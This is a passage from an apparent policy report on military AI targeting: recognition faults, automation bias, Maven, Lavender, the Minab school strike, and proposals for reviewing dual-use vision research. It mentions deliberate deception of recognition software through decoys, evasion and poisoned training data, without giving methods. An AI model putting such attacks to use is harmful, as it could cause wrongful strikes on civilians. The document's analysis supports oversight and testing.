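Deliberate deception includes decoys, patterns that confuse the software and false examples slipped into the training data. Ordinary measures sometimes cause recognition failures too. Molloy, Huybers and colleagues report in *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* that image recognition can fail "in some cases" when soldiers paint their weapons unusual colours, though their short summary gives no failure rate.

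Existing tests cover these faults better than most others. The Pentagon's live-fire rules require testers to include poisoned data and evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to fool the software. But armies mostly worry about enemy vehicles that escape detection, while the danger for civilians is that something harmless will look like a target, either by accident or because one side wants the other to be blamed for an atrocity. If asked, testers can examine both problems with the same equipment.

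### Missing labels for protected people and objects

The law of war protects civilians, medical staff, hospitals, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Recognition software can assign only the categories in its training labels. If these are "person" and "vehicle", it cannot label a vehicle as an ambulance.

Liezenga and colleagues used those two labels. To compare detectors from different sources, they merged more detailed civilian categories, including "ambulance", "fire truck" and "bus", with tanks and army lorries under "vehicle". This was a reasonable choice for a research comparison, and they did not intend the detectors for operations. They point out that a person would have to judge the threat from each vehicle. But with the merged labels, a detector that draws a box around an ambulance and labels it "vehicle" is scored as fully correct.

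When the labels used to test a target recognition system lack a necessary category, no increase in accuracy will fix the problem, because the test counts the dangerous result as correct. Testers can detect distribution shift and false alarms by using the right images, but a missing category won't show up as an error until somebody changes the labels.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting software to recognise aid workers or other humanitarian staff, and no standard for measuring whether it does. The article also says that protective emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, appear to be missing from military training data, though this is an inference because the data are secret. It proposes a pass-or-fail test in which software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present.

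The US manual gives this criticism some support. Its description of system safety mentions "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems" but not harm to bystanders. Testers must also examine bias and the consequences of errors, and they could consider civilians under those headings, but the text doesn't require them to.

Some of the missing labels would be easy to add. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows an ordinary detector picking out red crosses on the tents and lorries of a mobile military hospital. It rates other tasks, such as recognising surrender or a wounded soldier, as harder but not impossible. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests using object detection to watch the area around a target and alert the operator if more people appear. When developers leave out something that software can already recognise, the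 reason is a choice about requirements, not a limit of the technology.

Testing a new label takes effort because protected objects are rare. To be about 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of ambulances, testers need 300 independent examples without a miss, in different places and weather. The label could also create false reassurance, because an emblem may be dirty or facing away from the camera, and most civilians don't wear one. The absence of a detected emblem therefore doesn't establish that someone is a lawful target.

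Other differences cannot be reduced to a symbol. *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), by two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes software that treats any group of armed men as fighters, although they might be hunting or at a festival. The software could also treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, even though migrant workers commonly use them. Such errors are most likely when fighters wear no uniform and developers have to guess what hostile behaviour looks like.

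Bruun and Bo also warn that software may not detect some civilians at all. If the training images include few people in wheelchairs, a program that counts civilians near a target may leave them out, and an officer relying on the count will underestimate the harm. This would barely lower the program's average score. If 1 in 200 people in the test images uses a wheelchair, a program that missed every one of them could still have a recall of 99.5%. Testers would find the fault by reporting recall separately for each group, but they need enough examples of each, and collecting more pictures of local people can itself become a form of surveillance.

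### Which faults would surface in the test project

The university group would test its tracker on footage it had kept out of training, and the company would test the finished drone. The table assumes that both work competently.

| Fault | University's results | Weapon tests |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the background | Hidden if all the footage comes from the same few places | Visible if testers fly somewhere new |
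| Most alerts are false because targets are rare | Hidden if the footage is full of people and vehicles | Visible if testers use a realistic mix or do the calculation |
| Scores are badly calibrated | Usually not measured | Measured only if the programme adds it |
| The tracker switches to another vehicle | Counted, but may vanish in an average | Visible with several similar vehicles on the range |
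| Camouflage or deception defeats the network | Outside the purpose of a civil project | Part of normal military testing |
| An ambulance is just a "vehicle" | Counts as correct | Counts as correct unless somebody adds a label |

The group has no reason to separate ambulances from vans, because a camera drone should avoid hitting either. Its two labels suit the civil project, and a reviewer would have no grounds to object. When the company adapts the network, it can keep the labels and still meet every accuracy requirement. If a pilot marks a van and the tracker switches to an ambulance behind it, the drone will have no label that could make it turn away.

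## How operators and commanders use the output

Even if a tracker labels every vehicle correctly, the people who decide what to do with the labels can still kill someone by mistake. An officer may have too little time to check a recommendation, or a commander may approve a strike based on an old record. These problems depend on staffing, orders and the design of the screen, so tests of the software alone can't reveal them.

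### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust computers and other automated aids too much. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. In a commission error, an operator follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by attacking what the software has labelled a rocket launcher even though children are climbing on it. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the software has raised no alert. For example, an analyst might notice a playground beside a supposed barracks but say nothing because the software has not flagged the site.

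Operators may defer to the software because people avoid mental effort when a machine offers them an answer. They may defer partly because they will feel less guilty if the decision turns out badly, which is known as "moral buffering". Operators who seldom make such judgements themselves may also become worse at them over time.

Too little trust is also dangerous. An officer who has stopped believing a program's labels may attack a vehicle that the program has correctly labelled as an ambulance.

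### Time, quotas and confidence scores

The number of mistakes a human check catches can depend on how long officers spend on each target. Suppose, using invented figures, that software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are mistakes. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target need 167 working hours and might catch 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20 on the strike list. At 20 seconds each, they need less than six hours but might catch only 20, leaving 80 on the list, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

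Quotas make it harder to reject a recommendation, because the officer then has to find a replacement. They also create pressure to lower the score threshold. If a commander wants 100 targets a day and the software finds only 60 that score above 0.9, the staff can get the rest by accepting lower scores. The extra recommendations will probably be less reliable, and they arrive when the officers are already busy.

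A displayed confidence score can change how officers review a target. Without one, they need reasons to believe that a building is a weapons store. If the screen shows "93%", they may instead look for a reason to overrule the computer, and approve the strike if they don't find one quickly. But the score may be badly calibrated, and even a well-calibrated one would not show how many civilians are inside. Scores can still help officers decide which recommendations need the most time, provided that mistakes are more common among the low-scoring ones.

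Armies could measure how often officers catch an AI system's mistakes by planting known errors among its recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

### The Australian shoot/no-shoot experiment

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a screen change decisions to shoot. The Australian Army Research Centre published their study as Occasional Paper 42. The participants were cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in August 2024 and another 27 in September. About three-quarters were men, most were in their third year, and four reported combat experience.

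Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by remotely controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. Civilians in the area might carry weapons, so the cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in random order, in which a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object. They aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

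In half the clips, the stranger wore military or civilian clothing and came out of a cabin with a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers gave each version a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, which made 24 clips in total. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial decision-support program. A decision counted as correct if the cadet shot a person with a weapon or spared one with a camera or phone.

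The first group saw clear video, and the labels made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second group.

The study is a choice experiment, a market research method that varies several features at once to estimate how much each affects people's choices. The team fitted a separate logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct decision, for each type of clip at each picture quality. The table shows some of the predicted chances of a correct decision.

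| Person in the clip | Label | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military clothing, rifle | Incorrect | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Military clothing, rifle | Correct | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Military clothing, rifle | None | 95.1% | 69.6% |
| Military clothing, camera | Incorrect | 32.1% | 19.6% |
| Woman, gun | Incorrect | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Woman, gun | Correct | 96.5% | 93.2% |
| Woman, gun | None | 89.4% | 97.7% |
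| Woman, phone | Incorrect | 86.4% | 73.8% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The object mattered far more. Most cadets shot the person with the camera, which the researchers attribute to the camera's odd shape. A correct label would hardly have helped, since the model's coefficients imply that the cadets would still have been right only about 35% of the time in clear video and 16% in blurred video.

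The paper suggests that the cadets hesitated to shoot. It reports that in clear video they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures contradict the camera results. They would also give an overall score of 82.5% if there were equal numbers of armed and unarmed strangers, but the cadets scored 77.6%. The figures fit if they mean that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were. On that reading, almost a third of the shots in clear video hit someone unarmed, as did 37% in blurred video.

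The cadets were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. When the video was blurred, more of them reported that the labels had affected them. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

That distrust was reasonable because half the labels in the experiment were incorrect. Automation bias is most likely when software is usually right and operators have learned to rely on it. The researchers propose 80% reliability for future experiments. They acknowledge that the clips were simple and repetitive, with one obvious stranger and plenty of time to decide. Nobody was tired or in danger, and the labels had no confidence scores.

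The samples were also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the blurred cabin clips, for example, removing the label could have cut the odds of a correct decision by about two-thirds or slightly raised them, compared with the average for all label conditions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the worry about such software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. Their results support this for a gunner who can see the target and has time to decide, but are little evidence about an officer with a list of a thousand buildings.

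### Project Maven's change of purpose

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all their drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 the company said the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Thousands of its employees objected, and Google did not renew the contract, but other companies continued the work.

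In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed to Bloomberg that the military had used the software to help narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said that people checked its suggestions.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Palantir's current Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. The system suggests targets and helps staff compare ways of striking them, including the fuel and munitions needed. Planning that took hours or days now takes minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign that began in February.

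These accounts establish that the purpose changed, but not that Maven caused a particular wrongful death. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

An ethics reviewer in 2017 could have foreseen the change because the US military already used drones for strikes. Google's employees did foresee it, and their protest led to a new supplier but did not change the programme. The new review that Assaad and Dorsey recommend for such changes might have achieved more because it would have applied to every supplier.

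### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using AI to find targets. Aviv Kochavi, their former chief, said in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a newer system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. The military said Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to strike, helped it produce targets quickly. It also said its attacks caused little harm to people not involved in the fighting.

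The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a program that reportedly gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the allegations in April 2024, based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that at one stage Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, Where's Daddy, reportedly alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home.

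About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then approved its wide use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers described constant pressure for more targets and said the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant during the first weeks.

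The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that its officers assess the expected civilian harm individually for each strike. No independent body has published an examination of the system's records, so the officers' accounts remain allegations, though several of them agree on important details.

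If the accounts are accurate, the software was part of the problem, but the rules for using it mattered more. One source said that the training data for "Hamas operative" had included civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to mark people with similar habits. Commanders reportedly accepted a known error rate and shortened the check that could have caught the errors. The allowance for civilian deaths would have made even a correct identification dangerous for the target's family and neighbours.

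Reviewing the original research would probably have changed little. Lavender reportedly applied a common technique, learning from labelled examples, to personal and communications data. Spam filters use the same technique. A review of the finished system could have set a limit on the number of names per officer, but the limit would have worked only if commanders kept to it during a war.

### The school strike in Minab

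On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths, most of them children, but there is no final count.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". The administration has neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings.

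Several reports trace the mistake to old intelligence. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency declined to comment because of the investigation. The school was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Air Force Times reports that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had a website. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

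Some people in the military apparently had reason to doubt the record. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times investigation. The report also blames computer systems that did not exchange information. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's anonymous sources say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war.

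The role of AI is much less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school, but the answer is not public.

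Albergotti's sources blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. This account dates from March and relies partly on unnamed sources, so it isn't conclusive.

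In September, experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, and that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument about precautions. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the experts could have said more to make their case. The White House dismissed the council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

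On the present evidence, the harm came from an old record and from commanders who approved strikes despite warnings. Nobody has shown that perception software mistook the school for a military building. Guidance seems to have worked as intended, and the missile's accuracy made the error in the record deadlier. Reviewing the underlying computer vision research would not have prevented this, but reviewing the targeting database might have, for instance by requiring the software to block a target until somebody had checked a recent image. Commanders could still have overridden the block, but only one target at a time.

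### Whether AI makes strikes more discriminate

Supporters argue that AI can help armed forces avoid harming civilians. Software can compare thousands of satellite images, search public records and watch for people entering the area around a target. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, because comparing images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. He compares military AI to driverless cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, he believes, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

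The Minab case gives this argument some support, since the signs of a school were public and software could have found them with little effort. But the analyst's note and the database warnings already existed. An automatic alert would have prevented the strike only if somebody had seen it and acted on it. Software that used the same old record could also have repeated the mistake.

The comparison with cars is weaker. Driverless car companies count accidents and miles driven, so outsiders can compare accident rates. A comparison for military AI would need the number of civilians harmed per strike with and without the software, against similar targets and under the same rules of engagement. Armies publish few of these figures and may not collect them. Cohen reports that the Pentagon did not order the usual detailed intelligence review after the Minab strike, and that the review still had not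 begun by early July. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the review.

A lower rate of civilian deaths per strike would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If software halves that rate but lets an army attack three times as many targets, total deaths rise by 50%. Albergotti warns that automation could produce deadly errors "at scale". Commanders decide whether to carry out more strikes, and they may want faster targeting precisely so that they can attack more.

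In the Australian experiment, correct labels did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions. Better evidence would come from trials in which experienced officers review realistic target lists, with some officers using software that is usually right and others working without it. Until armies run such trials and publish the results, the claim that AI makes strikes more discriminate remains plausible but unproven.

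### The test project's pilot

In the version of the test project where a person chooses the target, the pilot sees boxes around people and vehicles and marks one. The university group never tested this step, because nobody flying its camera drone had to decide whom to kill. The company has to choose what appears on the screen, such as a confidence score or a reminder that the software cannot recognise ambulances.

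The army then decides how pilots use the drone. One unit might let them circle for a minute and abandon the attack if they have doubts. Another might expect ten strikes a day from each pilot, over a radio link that often fails in the last seconds. Both units would have the same network, with the same published accuracy, but pilots in the second would probably hit the wrong vehicle more often. Weapons testers could measure the difference by sending pilots on simulated missions under both sets of orders, with civilian vans among the targets.

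## Proposals for reviewing applied military AI research

Weapons testers can measure how pilots use a tracker, but by then the network is public and the company has a drone to sell. Some researchers therefore want an additional, earlier review. Universities and funders can't examine every project closely, so any such review needs a trigger, which is the feature of a project that starts it.

### Five ways to choose projects for review

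| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder or partner | Anything with defence money or a defence company, including harmless work | Civil projects that armies use later | Low, because the names are on the application |
| Stated purpose | Openly described weapons research | Projects whose authors mention only civil uses | Very low, but applicants gain by writing less |
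| Technology list | Listed methods, whoever pays for the work | New methods | High if the list is broad, and someone has to update it |
| Function in the weapon | Software that helps find, choose or hit targets | Research that is not yet part of a weapon | High for each system, because reviewers need engineers, test data and security clearances |
| Stage of development | Prototypes and field trials | Early research, which may be public before anyone builds a prototype | Few reviews, but late changes are expensive |

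Versions of all five already exist. The University of Antwerp's reporting duty depends on the funder and partners, and Horizon Europe's civil rule depends on the stated purpose. Export control relies on lists. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy is based on what a weapon does, and The Guild wants dual-use calls to focus on mature technology.

An agency can judge a review trigger as it would a detector, by its precision and recall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a civil agency funds 1,000 computer vision projects, and that 20 of them later contribute to weapons. A rule about defence partners sends 50 projects to review, including 5 of the 20. A list that includes detection and tracking sends 600, including 18 of the 20. The list has higher recall (90% against 25%) but lower precision (3% against 10%). If each review takes ten hours, the agency spends 500 hours under the rule and 6,000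 under the list.

Universities can also combine triggers. At Hasselt, a "yes" to any one of several questions starts a review, which catches more of the projects that need one. Requiring two conditions at once means fewer unnecessary reviews, but it also misses more projects that need review.

### Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition

Simmons-Edler and colleagues start from the function in the weapon. Their 2025 paper proposes special oversight for what it calls AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems, which must meet both of these criteria:

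1. The system needs machine learning in order to work, and this creates risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The system takes part in semi-autonomous or fully autonomous targeting and use of force. At least one capability that needs machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force or advises on them, with or without human oversight.

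The name is misleading, because the second criterion includes programs that only give advice. The paper's examples include Maven and Lavender, but it treats the Harpy, which chooses its own targets, as a conventional weapon with simple and predictable software. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a new weapon like the Harpy would need senior approval, while a program that recommends targets to a headquarters might not be covered.

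The test project's drone clearly meets both criteria if it selects its own target vehicles. It is less clear whether the version in which a pilot marks one vehicle does. Steering a munition seems like semi-autonomous use of force, but the pilot has already made the decision, so the tracker may contribute nothing to it. If the screen draws boxes around possible targets before the pilot chooses, the software is arguably advising the pilot. A regulator would need to settle this, since many guided weapons work in a similar way.

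The definition supports five recommendations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. A voluntary international consortium would set standards for testing, and each government would test its own weapons. Governments would also clarify when civilian AI infrastructure becomes a lawful military target. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can lose its protection if it contributes effectively to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a university laboratory or a data centre whose models end up in weapons.

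Under the fifth recommendation, each university or company would publish its own rules on the boundaries between civilian and military research, disclose its military funding and affiliations, and keep civilian staff, models, computers and money separate from military ones. Students and junior researchers would do classified work only if they chose to.

The paper mentions review boards only briefly, under this last recommendation. It says that boards to review the civil and military implications of AI projects "could be considered", on the model of biosafety and human subjects review. It doesn't specify who would sit on them, which projects they would see or whether they could reject any.

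This brevity makes sense, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues mainly fear that governments will overregulate civilian AI because it is so useful to armies, for instance by restricting publication or researchers' travel. A definition limited to weapons keeps regulators out of laboratories, so only the boards could examine the university's tracker.

Such boards could borrow a useful procedure from biosafety committees. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first guidelines for research on recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago, and institutional committees now oversee much of this work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the rules to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". An AI board could likewise approve most projects quickly. But biosafety committees mainly try to contain dangerous material, whereas researchers usually want a tracker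 to be used outside the laboratory.

### A veto over transfer and deployment

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose committees that can veto the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments produce plenty of knowledge about risks, but that nobody has the authority to act on it.

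Four events would start the procedure: accepting defence money, licensing a technology, deploying it, and releasing code or a model in a public repository. For a defence grant, university staff would have ten days to write a memo on foreseeable military uses. The committee would then have 30 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the grant would go ahead.

The paper's sample committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five of the eight votes. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year. Sahoo and colleagues insist that people from communities exposed to military AI and surveillance should have full votes and suggest paying them for their time.

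The proposed sample rule for autonomous systems covers only research that applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The research must also meet at least one of three conditions: a defence agency funded it, a defence organisation approached the researcher about using it, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. General usefulness for autonomous systems is not enough. Most software that recommends targets to an officer would also fall outside this rule.

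The paper is inconsistent about whether review should cover publication. One sample grant condition requires committee review before researchers publish, and a case study of face recognition describes publication as a missed chance for a veto. A university that adopted the proposal would have to decide whether its committee could delay papers, which would limit academic freedom much more than control over licences would.

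Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model. In a chain of *n* organisations, each with probability *α* of coordinating, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is:

- enforceable share = *α*ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*

With the default values of six organisations and *α* = 0.95, this is about 13%. A second equation describes competition, in which an organisation gains money by showing less restraint than its rivals. With the default values, restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model explains why voluntary restraint might fail. It also assumes that a veto raises the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to whatever level the committee imposes, so these results are not evidence that a real committee would succeed.

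KU Leuven's committee already has something close to such a veto, because its decisions bind researchers. It issued six refusals in seven years, which suggests that a university would use a veto sparingly.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried a gentler approach since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review examines risks to society that an IRB leaves out, and researchers awarded grants by a major AI funding programme at the university must complete the review before they receive the money. Every applicant takes part, so nobody has to identify a project as military first.

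Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the review's first year. Applicants attach a statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. The programme first selects proposals for funding on merit. At least two members of a panel, one of them from outside the project's field, then read each selected proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel either passes the project with comments or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

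The panel examined 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. A survey reached the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their research design. With so few replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

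Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the ethics review. The survey also can't show whether any project became less harmful, because researchers may change a design without changing what an army could do with it.

One of the smaller grants resembled the test project. The researchers planned to build AI models that analyse remote sensing data for sustainability work, and warned that armies and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance. They considered the added risk small because such states could already collect the necessary data, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panel replied that naming a malicious use doesn't prevent it, and suggested studying how people in each area were already being surveilled. It then passed the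 project without asking for a response.

The exchange took place before the researchers received funding, earlier than almost any other review of civil AI work. But the promise covered only the researchers' own actions. The risk they named was surveillance by authoritarian governments, so the case doesn't show how the panel would have treated lawful strikes by a democratic government.

The review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024, according to a submission from people involved in the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of projects. If possible misuse triggered a review, most AI research would therefore qualify, which is a reason to ask all researchers a few questions instead. Stanford HAI also advises judging a technology in the context where it is used, because the same tool raises different problems in a hospital and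 a school.

Researchers on one project developed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. They realized from the form's examples that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more. The panel began to develop a framework for such cases in biomedicine. Researchers can evidently identify a serious misuse when asked, at least when the harm is close to their own subject.

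### The US policy on dangerous biology

Since 2012, biologists have had a special review for research that could cause great harm. The original US policy covered 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. A project needed review only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed kind of experiment. The lists made the rule easy to apply, but they did not include coronaviruses.

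A 2024 version widened the coverage, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines in his order passed without a new policy, and there were signs that the government was still funding risky virology. The new policy appeared in July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

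The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any biological agent. It keeps seven outcomes that closely follow the experiments of 2012. The government will not fund research that aims at one of them, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely could lead to such an outcome needs a review, which works as follows:

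1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project falls into either group.
2. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five qualified members analyse its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A single independent body advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
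5. If the project receives money, the university committee checks it at least once a year.

The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the cases in which researchers answered "no". Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Most checks on civil AI research also start from what applicants write about themselves, but have no comparable audit.

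Removing the list has caused problems of its own. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Huxiu also reports that about half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects will stay on hold until agencies issue detailed rules, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

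A short list of agents missed dangerous ones, while a broad description of harm has stopped work that many scientists consider safe. There is no good public measure of how many accidents or attacks either version prevented. The list of outcomes has lasted much better than the list of agents, which suggests that an AI rule should also name harmful results before methods.

### Why a list suits vision methods less well

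A dangerous pathogen is a physical thing that a laboratory has to obtain, store and contain. A reviewer can learn from the proposal which organism the researchers will use and how they want to change it. Making a virus spread more easily is also dangerous, whoever does it.

Anyone can copy a tracking network in seconds, the proposal doesn't reveal who will use it, and better recall is not a harm in itself. Listing "object detection" and "tracking" would cover much of computer vision, while listing only "munition seekers" would miss the university group. Researchers could also easily describe their work in other words, as they already do when they call people "objects".

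The biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even on designs for new organisms, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to use the results to create or modify a dangerous agent. For a tracker, the equivalent point would be installation in a weapon, which favours basing the trigger for review on function. But making a pathogen takes a laboratory and rare skills, whereas a small company can put a downloaded network in a drone, so waiting until installation gives reviewers less time than they have in biology.

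A list could still work for a few products. Radar images of tanks, software that matches those images to a library of enemy vehicles, and programs that pair targets with munitions have few civil uses, so a funder could list them without affecting most researchers.

### Objections to wider review

The hardest objection to answer is that nearly all the methods are generic. If a review stopped the university's tracker, the company could use one of many others, or train its own from published papers. The public would lose a tool for finding missing people, and the drone would probably fly anyway. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition answers this objection best because it excludes general methods until somebody uses them for targeting. Stanford's panel answers it partly, because it asks about the particular project and rarely stops it, while a broad technology list doesn't answer it.

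Researchers also cannot foresee what strangers will do with their results. *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024), from COGR, an association of US research universities, calls predicting this for basic research an "impossible task". COGR is right about particular users, but kinds of use are easier to predict, as the remote sensing and toxicity projects at Stanford show. A form can reasonably ask about kinds of use, but it would be unfair to punish researchers for failing to predict one. The biology policy might do so if agencies applied its penalties to AI.

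Another objection is that reviews could restrict academic freedom. Reviews take time, and a committee that dislikes a country's wars might block research for political reasons. Researchers might avoid difficult subjects, or move to companies with fewer rules, as COGR warns. Publication also exposes mistakes. Researchers could find the background problem in MSTAR's radar images because the Pentagon had released them.

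This objection applies most strongly to the veto, even with its appeals and 30-day limit. Stanford's review interferes less, although a researcher who needs the money may not feel free to ignore the panel. COGR suggests a still lighter process, in which a funder would identify its riskier programmes and require a detailed assessment only for those. Other applicants would sign a standard statement that they had considered the risks and found no significant ones. This would save much work, but a general tracking project would probably require only the statement.

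Rivals may not follow the same rules. China's National University of Defense Technology published the largest of the radar datasets used to test target recognition, so a refusal at one Western university would hardly slow the field. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that governments may resist regulating alone for fear of losing an advantage. Their testing standards avoid much of the problem, because an army that tests its weapons properly gets more reliable weapons even if its enemies don't test theirs. Sahoo and colleagues reply that universal rules would burden everyone equally, but they cannot make foreign universities adopt them.

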